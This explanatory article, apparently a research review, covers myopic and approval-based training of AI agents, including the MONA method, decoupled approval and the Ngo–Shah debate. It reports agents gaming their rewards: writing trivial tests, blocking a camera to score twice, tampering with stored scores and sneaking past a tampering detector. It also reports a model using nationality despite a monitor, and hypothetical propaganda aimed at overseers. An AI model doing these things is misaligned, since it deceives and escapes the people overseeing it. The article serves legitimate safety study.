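Suppose four of sixteen solutions are correct and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Each solution's advantage applies to all of its tokens, which could number in the tens of thousands. Training therefore reinforces a wrong line in a solution with the right answer, along with the rest of the solution.

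During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although its training did not reward those steps separately.

DeepSeek gave two reasons for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. In large-scale training, the language model found ways to score highly without doing the task well, and retraining the reward model took extra computation and complicated the process. DeepSeek also suspected that making a model follow human patterns of reasoning would stop it from finding better ones. This resembles Leike and colleagues' worry that approval limits an agent's ingenuity.

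According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek abandoned step-level reward models early in the project because, in general reasoning, its developers found it hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that models trained directly on step-level scores can exploit flaws in the scoring model. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-level reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

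None of this shows that a short horizon was the problem. DeepSeek rejected learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because the model being trained exploited them. It still used learned models of preference for writing and other open-ended requests, where no automatic check exists. It limited these to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead the model to exploit them too.

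DeepSeek's method also did not extend the horizon beyond a single reply. R1-Zero's training scored one complete solution and ended the episode there, as single-turn RLHF does. If the whole solution counts as one action, both have a horizon of one. R1-Zero differed in using an automatic check instead of the judgement of a person or a reward model, so nobody had to say which lines of reasoning had helped.

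### Giving credit to the turns of an agent

An agent that uses tools may work over many turns, searching a database, reading the result and acting on it. According to *TRACE* (2026), a reward at the end of such a task doesn't show which turns made success more likely. But turns are harder to score than lines of mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that it is not clear-cut whether a single action was correct, so developers have to estimate this from outcomes.

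Researchers have tried many ways to evaluate individual steps. Some methods in *From Reasoning to Agentic* ask a language model to judge each turn, and others train a critic to estimate values. *VETTA* (2026) learns values for both turns and tokens, and reports that combining them improves performance. These values take account of later results, so the improvement is evidence for better long-horizon credit assignment, not for myopic training.

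Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, show what can go wrong when scores for single turns don't account for the turns' later effects. Their agent handled requests from a shop's customers, and a program checked the shop's database at the end. To exchange an item, the agent had to look up the customer, retrieve the order, find a replacement and record the exchange. Only the last step changes the database. In 98% of attempts, all the visible progress came in one turn, although success took five to eight tool calls in sequence.

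For a successful exchange with a total advantage of 1, the possible ways of giving credit look like this:

| Turn | Credit for visible progress in this turn | Equal credit for every turn | Credit for progress from this turn onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the customer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Retrieve the order | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Find a replacement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Record the exchange | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first column of credit, the look-ups are like the basket for a fully myopic robot. They are necessary but bring no immediate reward, so training doesn't reinforce them. In the last column, each turn receives the ordinary undiscounted return, so earlier turns get credit for the reward at the final step.

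To compare the methods fairly, Zhou and colleagues collected one batch of attempts per run and updated copies of the same model on it. They then scored how well the agent met the conditions of new tasks, from 0 to 1. The untrained model averaged 0.522. Giving every turn equal credit raised this to 0.563, while concentrating credit on turns with visible progress lowered it to 0.510. Concentrating credit on random turns instead gave 0.513, so targeting visible progress had no clear benefit. In a further test, crediting each turn for progress from that turn onwards did as well as crediting the whole chain.

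These differences are small, come from five runs or fewer after a single update, and might change with longer training, but they fit the theory. When scores reward only immediate progress, a long horizon gives the look-ups the credit they would otherwise miss. Approval could do the same if the overseer knew that the look-ups were necessary. In a simulated task, Zhou and colleagues found that concentrating credit on turns known to be correct beat equal credit only when the scores identified about 80% of the necessary turns as correct. They estimate that the shop's database check identifies about 15%.

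Training on outcomes may also teach something that single-step scores don't measure. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after training on final results over many turns. They put both versions in the same situations, sampled 16 actions from each and averaged their quality. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they could calculate the exact value of each move. In a programming task, they counted how many tests the code passed after each step.

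The trained model completed more tasks, but its individual steps were no better on average. It chose the better action in 42.8% of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8% in the programming task. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, it chose the better action in 65.7% and 67.3% of situations. Starting from the same mistakes, it solved FrozenLake 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the untrained model, and the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9%.

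This doesn't contradict the result that accurate approval is enough. The loss from a poor choice depends on the situation and on how often the agent meets it, so an agent's choices can get worse on average over a fixed set of situations even as it finishes more tasks. But to teach a myopic agent the same skill, an overseer would have to judge actions accurately after mistakes, when the situation may be unfamiliar. Relying on recovery is also risky, as Zhu and colleagues point out, because an agent that handles payments or databases may be unable to undo an error.

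The trained model also lost much of its advantage when it had few turns. Accurate step scores reduced this loss in FrozenLake, where a computer can calculate the value of every move. BFCL, a test of tool use, has no exact way to score each step. There, two methods that give more detailed credit did no better under tight turn limits than training on outcomes alone.

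## Does short-sighted training stop agents from exploiting their reward over several steps?

In small experiments, short-sighted training has stopped agents from learning exploits that take several steps, even when the overseer wasn't looking for them. It works when the overseer bases approval on a forecast of where an action will lead, but the exploits can come back if approval reflects what happened afterwards. Short-sighted training also doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step.

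### An exploit in two steps

*Reward hacking* means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. Suppose a household robot's reward depends on how tidy the room looks in a photograph that a mounted camera takes at the end of the day. In the morning the robot nudges the camera so that it shows only half of the floor. In the evening it pushes all the toys into the other half. Neither step would earn the reward without the other.

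Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step* reward hacking. In *single-step* reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself, for example when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. But an exploit spread over many steps can be hard to notice, because each step may look harmless and early steps may interfere with the evaluation of later ones.

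MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", is meant to prevent multi-step exploits that nobody notices. The agent learns to choose

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big( r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \big)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Nudging the camera has an immediate reward of zero, so training reinforces it only if the overseer thinks it will help to get the room tidy. The overseer doesn't have to suspect a trick. If nudging the camera merely looks pointless, it scores lower than picking up a toy.

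A programmer can build this from a standard policy gradient algorithm. After each episode, the program splits the record into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each reward, and updates the policy as usual.

### Which consequences count in training

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the agent's incentives with a *causal influence diagram*. This is a drawing with an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects, in which some of the boxes stand for decisions and others for the quantities that training maximises, called utilities. Let $s_i$ be the state that follows action $a_i$. For an ordinary agent, the diagram contains the path

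$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_T \to r_T$$

and a similar path to every reward along the way. For a MONA agent, the only paths from $a_i$ to a utility are

$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^I \qquad \text{and} \qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^A$$

The theorem follows from checking the diagrams for *control incentives*, using a test from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues. An agent has a control incentive on a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. Such an incentive is possible exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has one on the state right after its action and on the two rewards for that action, but on nothing later.

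When the robot nudges the camera, the photograph still changes, so the arrows between them stay in the diagram. But the photograph's reward is not a utility for the morning's decision, so the morning's update does not include it.

The theorem leaves two gaps. First, the approval is a utility, so the agent has an incentive to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. Second, the theorem concerns what training reinforces, but a model may have a tendency to exploit its reward that came from somewhere else. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour.

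### The same scores, used differently

An agent scored on each step still has an incentive to exploit its reward over several steps if the training algorithm adds up the scores, as with the padded mathematics solutions. The agent can raise its total score by taking a step that scores slightly worse but makes a later step score much better. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in June 2025 that some researchers had used "process supervision" to mean exactly what MONA does. The term now usually means rewarding individual steps but still maximising the sum of those rewards.

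The main experiment in the MONA paper isolates this difference. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had to solve programming problems in two steps:

1. It read the problem and wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness.
2. It read the problem again together with its tests, and wrote a program. The score was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length.

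This represents a developer who cannot independently check the final program and has to rely partly on the agent's own checks. The agent can exploit this by writing tests that are correct but too easy.

The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests get a perfect rating and the program passes seven out of ten, while easy tests get a rating of 0.8 and the program passes them all. Leaving out the length penalty, the scores are:

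| Tests | Step 1 | Step 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Easy | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

Ordinary training reinforces the first step according to the sum of the scores, which favours easy tests, whereas MONA favours thorough tests because it uses only the first column of scores.

Farquhar and colleagues trained on 649 problems and evaluated on 500, judging the finished programs with high-quality tests that neither method used in training. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so they prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" and write an incorrect solution, so that training had room to improve its performance. They believe this prompt subtly affected what the model tried during training.

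Each method was run ten times using the same scores. Under ordinary training, the recorded reward climbed, but performance on the separate tests was poor. MONA received a lower reward, but its programs did better on the separate tests. Both methods tried the exploit during training, so MONA's advantage did not come from failing to find it.

The exploit grew gradually. One task was to write a program that capitalises the first and last letter of each word. Partway through training, the ordinary model tested its program only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a blank space. Both models had improved at programming by then, but the exploit was not yet clearly visible in the training curves.

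After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model typically wrote one trivial test and repeated it ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. The ordinary model's program returned its input, `A`, while the MONA model's program returned `sorted(A)`. The shorter answer also saves eight characters, which reduces the length penalty by 0.016. Later, the ordinary model wrote programs that returned a fixed value regardless of the input.

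### What if the easy tests had looked just as good?

Filan raised a possible problem with this result. The rater's written instructions give full marks to any valid and correct test, so ten copies of one easy test should score as well as ten varied ones. Under those instructions, MONA gives the model the same reward for easy tests as for harder ones.

Lindner gave two reasons why the MONA model kept writing better tests. First, it didn't start out with a habit of writing trivial ones, and nothing in its training pushed it towards them. Second, he thinks the rater gives thorough tests slightly higher scores, although its instructions mention only validity and correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded only correctness, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Lindner argues that the rater is a fair stand-in for a person who can't judge tests perfectly but would find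 ten identical ones odd.

For MONA to prevent an exploit, the overseer therefore doesn't need to recognise it, but its first step must look at least slightly worse to them than an honest first step. If the two look equally good, the result depends on what the model already tends to do. If the exploit's first step looks better, MONA will train the model to take it.

The paper's other experiment with language models gave a similar result. Under ordinary training, a model learned to base decisions on loan applicants' nationality despite a monitor, but under MONA it did not. An experiment on auctions was inconclusive. The researchers expected that two agents under ordinary training would take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents ended up bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA.

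### Blocking the camera

In the two-step tasks, MONA's horizon is only one step shorter than the whole episode. To study longer exploits, Farquhar and colleagues used Camera Dropbox, a grid of 16 squares containing two boxes, with a hole in one corner. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera sees a box go in. The designer wants one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then get both boxes into the hole unseen.

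Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves and the exploit takes 15. The intended route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the exploit earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that maximises total reward will block the camera.

The researchers based the approval on a policy that does the task as intended, calculating how much reward it would get from each position. A move in the wrong direction puts this policy two moves further behind than a move in the right direction, so its approval is about 0.02 lower. That difference was enough for a fully myopic agent to do the task properly, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

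The researchers then added random noise to the approval. Because the differences between moves can be as small as 0.02, even modest noise can change which move looks best. The noisier the approval, the longer the horizon an agent needed to do the task well. A longer horizon lets an agent take into account the reward for the first box, but a still longer one also includes the reward for the second. Even with a lot of noise, agents with a suitable intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

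Finding that horizon in practice would be difficult. In a modified version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the longest safe horizon grew with the number of boxes. A designer who doesn't know about an exploit won't know how many steps it takes, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend a conservative estimate. Even a horizon shorter than the exploit doesn't guarantee safety, because the early steps may score well for some other reason and bring the agent close enough to complete the rest within its horizon.

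Very noisy approval can be worse than no approval. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they blocked the camera less often than agents with very noisy approval.

Another test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent. This is evidence that MONA doesn't work only by steering agents away from the exploit before they find it.

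The weakness of Camera Dropbox as evidence is that the researchers derived the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. The experiment shows that a myopic agent will follow approval based on good foresight, but not that anyone could provide such approval.

### Six ways to form approval

MONA can fail if the overseer bases approval on accurate predictions of a flawed reward, because the approval then teaches the agent the exploit. In Camera Dropbox, such an overseer would approve of blocking the camera, because doing so leads to a recorded score of 1.85 instead of 0.95. The approval in the experiment worked because it came from a policy that never used the exploit.

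Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the test-writing task, they are:

1. **The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves.** They approve of tests that would help them write a good program. This is among the safest options, but the agent can learn only first steps that the overseer could make use of.
2. **The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on.** They don't see what the agent does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this often to be the right choice, and used it in the test-writing experiment.
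3. **The overseer asks a better forecaster.** This could be a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. A trader who realises that easy tests lead to high scores will bet on a high score, and the overseer may approve of the tests without learning why.
4. **The overseer finishes the task and uses the score they get.** They may do this in a simulator or in the real world. It rules out exploits that they would almost never carry out, but the agent can learn to nudge them into completing one without realising it.
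5. **The agent finishes the task in a simulator.** If the simulator is perfect, this has much the same incentives as ordinary training. If it isn't, the agent at least can't learn exploits that depend on something the simulator leaves out.
6. **The agent finishes the task in the real world and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name.

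Farquhar and colleagues tried the fourth option in the loan task, using a frozen language model in place of the overseer. The frozen model took over after the first step, and its final score served as approval. The agent's training was still myopic, but the decisions again came to depend on nationality. The agent can learn which first steps make a frozen model score well, even though that model can't learn to cooperate with the agent.

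According to Filan, the danger arises when the overseer foresees a high score but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the score won't reward the setup for it, and one who foresees both the score and the trick will disapprove. For example, an agent might hand a job to a company or a computer program that is sure to deliver the requested result by means the overseer can't follow. Lindner agreed that MONA fails in such cases. He thinks they are less likely than the other two cases, but he accepts that a prediction market could produce one.

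This advice seems to contradict the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which showing evaluators the simulated consequences stopped a chatbot from misleading customers, but the two experiments concern different exploits. The chatbot gave a false picture of what would happen, which evaluators could correct by seeing the outcome. An agent that blocks a camera changes what the outcome looks like, so an evaluator who waits sees only the doctored version. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep basing approval on foresight and to address single-step deception in other ways, such as giving the overseer better tools.

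### When an action corrupts its own score

Some exploits pay off immediately, so a short horizon doesn't remove them. If the household robot can reach the device that records its scores, a single movement might raise the score it receives for that movement. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the overseer scores the other, which is called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its score.

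Suppose the robot chooses between tidying, which deserves an approval of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score comes in. It is equally likely to choose either at first. If the overseer scores the action that the robot takes, tidying gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the robot learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the robot tampers half the time whichever action the overseer is asked to score, which adds 5 to the average score of both. Tidying then averages 6 and tampering 5, which keeps the correct difference of 1.

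In general, let $k$ be the query, $\delta(s,k)$ its true approval and $c$ the corruption that results from the action taken. The average policy gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k|s)\big]$$

The two actions are independent, so the corruption factors out. The last factor is zero for the same reason that subtracting the value of the state doesn't change the average update in COACH. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average update, even if the overseer doesn't know about it.

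The proof assumes that approval is accurate, so that choosing the most approved action at each step also gives the best long-run result. It also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real situations. It fails when an action raises the score only of queries about itself, such as when a robot persuades its owner to approve of robots using persuasion. Decoupling also makes the overseer's job harder, because they have to judge actions whose results they never see.

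Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The program stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push around. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored score was ever more than 10 away from the true one:

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
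| Myopic, approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Myopic, decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with scores the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The myopic agent without decoupling tampered when it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but it didn't seek them out. This fits the theory behind MONA, since tampering was immediately worthwhile but preparing to tamper was not. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it, which presumably bumped into the blocks by accident. In a second pair of agents, based on a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

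The penalty failed because the agent evaded the detector by moving each block a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Myopia may not be the only cause of the fall from 78% to 18%, because the agents also learned from different signals. The ordinary agent learned from rewards, while the myopic agents learned from the approval of a neural network trained on the true scores. Most agents also had only two runs, and the ordinary agent's results varied by 20 percentage points between runs.

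### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

Real overseers won't have a perfect policy from which to calculate approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is a first attempt to find out what happens when a program has to learn the approval from examples. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed.

He first checked the data that the MONA team released. In 91.5% of episodes, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it did the task as intended. The MONA agent never used the exploit and did the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes. These figures confirm the original comparison, but they come from the original training runs, so they are not an independent replication.

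For his own runs, Heath trained two simple classifiers on recorded moves. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to an exploit. The learned overseer's approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run with a learned overseer, the agent again never used the exploit, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

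Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to exploit its reward. His best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the exploit back. These were small pilots by one author in one toy environment, and he ran most versions only once. He also trained his overseer on examples of the exploit, whereas MONA is attractive mainly because it should work when nobody can provide such examples.

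### Single-step exploits and the case for waiting

MONA was never meant to prevent one of the exploits possible in the test-writing experiment. In the second step, the model could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output, without solving the problem. Lindner said that the model sometimes did this, more often under ordinary training, and that the length penalty helped discourage it.

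He argues that single-step exploits are easier to catch because the agent can do less in one step. That depends on how long the step is. An agent that works unsupervised for a day before anyone scores it could hide an elaborate scheme in a single step. Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, an overseer might stop a research agent after an hour and judge its approach, whereas an ordinary developer would let it work for a day and judge the result.

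When they released the paper in January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because those systems were too weak and their uses too low-stakes to justify giving up good strategies that an overseer can't appreciate. They recommended trying better monitoring first. But they also warned that an agent trained by ordinary methods to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of stopping it, and compared this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic. They would therefore consider MONA earlier for a safety property where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable and the monitor can't be trusted to find them all. Their advice depends on how capable agents are and what people use them for, so it may not apply to later systems.

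Lindner described the usual single-reply form of RLHF as "kind of MONA already". For agents that work over many turns, he said in June 2025 that his team had hoped to produce a realistic demonstration but had not managed to. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two of MONA's developers, wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their safety team at Google DeepMind now focuses more on getting its work into production. This is not by itself evidence that Google trains any of its models with MONA.

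## If the overseer supplies the foresight, what is gained?

If an overseer can already tell which actions will turn out well, a developer could turn that knowledge into an ordinary reward and train a far-sighted agent on it. In the 2020 essay "Arguments against myopic training", AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training makes feedback harder to give without clearly making the agent safer. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, replied that people's mistakes do less damage when they judge actions than when they define rewards. Later experiments are relevant to parts of this dispute, but its central question, how a capable overseer would decide what to approve, is still unresolved.

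### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano set out the original proposal in his December 2014 essay "Approval-directed agents". In it, a machine, Arthur, works for a person, Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed machine, which chooses whatever best brings about some outcome.

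Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under him and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best option and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Suppose Hugh instead gives −100 to crossing a bridge that will collapse, 1 to crossing one that won't, and 0.9 to the detour. Crossing now has an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. Hugh ranks the options correctly both times, but Arthur doesn't know whether the bridge will collapse, so he has to average over the ratings Hugh might give, and the size of those ratings affects his choice.

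Christiano's main argument for safety was that errors would be mild. If the overseer, Hugh, felt apathetic and rated everything superficially, the agent, Arthur, would do a half-hearted job and Hugh would soon notice. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the error, because a correction would stop it from achieving that goal. However, Arthur only carries out plans that look good to both of them, so the weaker one limits what Arthur can do. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving them together.

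His essay describes how a machine makes decisions, while Ngo's criticises a way of training one. Some of the later confusion comes from treating the decision process and the training method as the same thing.

### The cost of judging in advance

Ngo's first premise is that a myopic agent can compete with an ordinary one only if the approval it receives reflects long-term consequences. The overseer then has to foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use, so it probably has to be more intelligent than the agent. Someone training an ordinary agent only has to recognise a good outcome. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have been delayed by years or decades if its developers had needed to understand the advantages of each of its moves before training it.

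Shah agreed that this would be a significant handicap if people could specify rewards correctly. But he pointed out that somebody has to predict distant consequences anyway, because nobody can wait 100 years to score one action. Ngo accepted this for plans that take years or decades, and said his argument applied less to agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. The handicap is clearest when results arrive soon. In the case of the furniture shop's emails, an ordinary agent's overseer can wait for the customer's answer and score that.

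Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with random play count against the strongest version of this premise. In about two-thirds of their benchmark tasks, a forecast based on random moves was enough to pick the best action, so the overseer would not have needed to be cleverer than the agent. But those tasks were games and small grids, and Ngo was mainly concerned with agents that find new strategies in the world.

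### Turning approval into a reward

The second premise is that approval and reward can teach the same behaviour. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's approval of action $a$ in state $s$, with all the expected consequences included, and let $s'$ be the next state. Ngo converts it into an ordinary reward by subtracting the discounted approval of the best next action:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

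Moving the last term to the other side gives $M(s,a) = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$. This is the equation that defines the optimal action value $Q^*$ for the reward $R$. An ordinary agent that learns to maximise the sum of $R$ therefore ranks actions as $M$ does.

A robot with two steps left and a discount factor of 0.9 shows how the numbers work:

| Situation | Action | Approval | Best approval at the next step | Converted reward |
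|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Fetch the basket | +1 | +1 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| Start | Pick up one toy | −1 | +1 | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 |
| Holding the basket | Fill it | +1 | none | +1 |
| Holding the basket | Wander off | −1 | none | −1 |
| Holding one toy | Put it away | +1 | none | +1 |
| Holding one toy | Drop it | −1 | none | −1 |

Fetching the basket and filling it earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. Picking up one toy and putting it away earns −1.9 + 0.9 × 1 = −1. For each first action, the best total equals the approval the overseer gave that action, so the far-sighted robot fetches the basket too.

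The conversion also removes the loop that trapped the far-sighted robot in the corridor, where the trainer gave +1 for a step forward and −0.5 for a step back. With no discounting, a step forward now earns 1 − 1 = 0, a step back earns −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the step through the door still earns 1. Each round trip now totals −1.5, so the robot walks to the door. The far-sighted agents in Knox and Stone's maze failed because they added up approval as if it were reward, so their failure is not evidence against Ngo's premise.

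Shah doubted that anyone would want to make this conversion, because the overseer's approval has already solved the credit assignment problem and the agent would have to solve it again. Ngo agreed that myopic training would do better when the conversion is this mechanical. He thought far-sighted training would be useful when the overseer used later rewards to correct earlier misjudgements, for example by judging a speech after seeing the audience's reaction. He also acknowledged that the maximum is hard to calculate when there are too many possible actions to check.

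One commenter on the essay objected that the existence of an equivalent reward can't by itself show that a myopic agent is dangerous. If the overseer picked approval scores at random, the conversion formula would still produce a reward that made the resulting behaviour optimal, yet nobody would expect an agent that follows random scores to seize power. The argument also needs a premise about how overseers form their approval.

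The equivalence also fails if the agent can alter its own feedback. Ngo conceded that an ordinary agent would learn to seek out chances to raise its score, and that a myopic agent should not systematically do so. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues later trained apple-collecting agents that behaved this way. The myopic ones tampered when they came across the blocks but didn't go looking for them. Ngo still thought the difference would matter little in practice. Changing the code of a real training process is hard, so he expected that an agent that managed it would already have wanted to. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because the simulated blocks were easy to push.

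### Power and propaganda

Ngo's third premise is that useful approval will encourage some of the same dangerous behaviour as a useful reward. If an overseer wants as many berries as possible, approves of actions that will lead to more of them, and forecasts correctly, it will approve of an agent acquiring land, money and influence, because these help the agent gather berries. Researchers call such aims *convergent instrumental subgoals* because they help with almost any final goal. The overseer could withhold approval from an agent that gains power in unauthorised ways, but Ngo replied that a designer who notices the same behaviour could equally subtract reward for it.

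His example of manipulation is an agent that learns to write bestselling novels, one paragraph at a time. The agent plans a book containing pro-AI propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, is influenced by the predicted propaganda, and gives the opening a slightly higher score. Training then strengthens the habit of planning to manipulate the overseer, although no single paragraph could have manipulated anyone.

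An overseer who can't predict the later text in that much detail is safe from it, but also can't approve of any other plan that depends on such detail. Ngo thought that honest work probably needs finer detail than manipulation does. To supervise the building of a rocket in a simulation, an overseer has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts it will need, whereas a persuasive passage can be reworded a good deal and still persuade. If manipulation needed the finer detail instead, an overseer could foresee enough to approve honest work but too little to be manipulated.

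Filan put this argument to David Lindner in their 2025 interview and added a variant in which the overseer doesn't quite realise that the predicted text is propaganda, but approves because they see that the book will sell, so the propaganda doesn't have to persuade them. *Open Problems with Myopia* treats the example as a trade-off. Hiding the propaganda from the overseer protects them from it but makes their forecasts worse. If they disapprove of whatever they can't assess, the agent can learn only actions with immediate benefits that are easy to explain.

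MONA's test-writing experiment offers some evidence that the middle ground exists. The rater foresaw enough to favour useful tests, but not enough to favour the trivial tests that made high scores possible later. Farquhar and colleagues add that an agent gains no approval from a strategy the overseer can't understand, and will probably lose something by pursuing one. However, the test-writing task had only two steps and the exploit didn't involve persuading anyone, so Ngo's harder case remains untested.

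### Are mistakes in approval less dangerous?

Shah's main reply was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. His example was a boat in a racing game that learned to go round in circles because its automated reward favoured this. A person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling.

Suppose a meter of room tidiness reads 0.1 too high on every step while a lamp shines on it. Moving the lamp takes 20 steps, each with a penalty of 1, and leaves 980 steps. A far-sighted robot that doesn't discount future rewards gains 98 − 20 = 78 by moving the lamp, so an error of 0.1 per step makes a pointless plan the best one. A person watching the robot head for the lamp sees only wasted effort. Even if they overrate a step by 0.1, they score it at −0.9, which is worse than the 0 for standing still, so a myopic robot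 leaves the lamp alone.

But if the overseer approves of whatever will raise the meter's total, they will score the first step towards the lamp at 78, when the plan is really worth −20. The same fault in the meter that caused an error of 0.1 in the reward now causes an error of 98 in the approval. Ngo argued more generally that what matters is the size of the error in the process that generates approval. Farquhar and colleagues later similarly warned developers that accurate forecasts of a flawed reward will teach a MONA agent the exploit.

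Shah's claim, taken literally, doesn't follow from the mathematics of approximate values. If every reward over $T$ steps is within $e$ of the right one, the total for any plan is within $eT$ of the right total, so an agent that maximizes these rewards loses at most $2eT$. The same bound holds for approval with errors of at most $e$, but errors in approval are harder to keep that small because each score has to sum up a whole future. Even small errors in approval can cause serious losses, as with the agent that kept waiting because its overseer slightly underrated finishing. Shah's claim therefore depends on the kinds of mistakes people actually make, and he did present it as a claim about people.

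Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, defended a similar view. He argued that if he rewarded an agent when he had a fun day, a sufficiently capable agent might take over the world to guarantee that he had one. If he instead approved of actions that he thought would lead to a fun adventure, the agent could take over only if he approved of a long series of steps, and Turner doubted that so many separate judgements would add up to a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgements aren't really separate, because Turner would be asking the same question about every step, so whatever misled him about one could mislead him about all of them.

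Ngo and Shah eventually agreed that their main disagreement was over whether people can judge an action other than by estimating how good its consequences are. Shah thought that people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted that they reach this view by predicting outcomes. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that it would be much harder to approve individual actions in an unfamiliar strategy than to reward its results. He asked why an overseer who scores an action by imagining its results shouldn't instead wait and look at them.

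The dog-training experiments by Ho and colleagues suggest that both were partly right about people. Some participants scored whether each move was correct, and about as many mostly scored where the dog ended up. But the experiments used a garden with nine tiles, and the answer could be quite different for difficult work. For such work, Shah hoped for an overseer more capable than the agent, built by a method such as iterated amplification. Ngo said he would need to think more about what happens inside such an overseer.

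### May the overseer wait and see?

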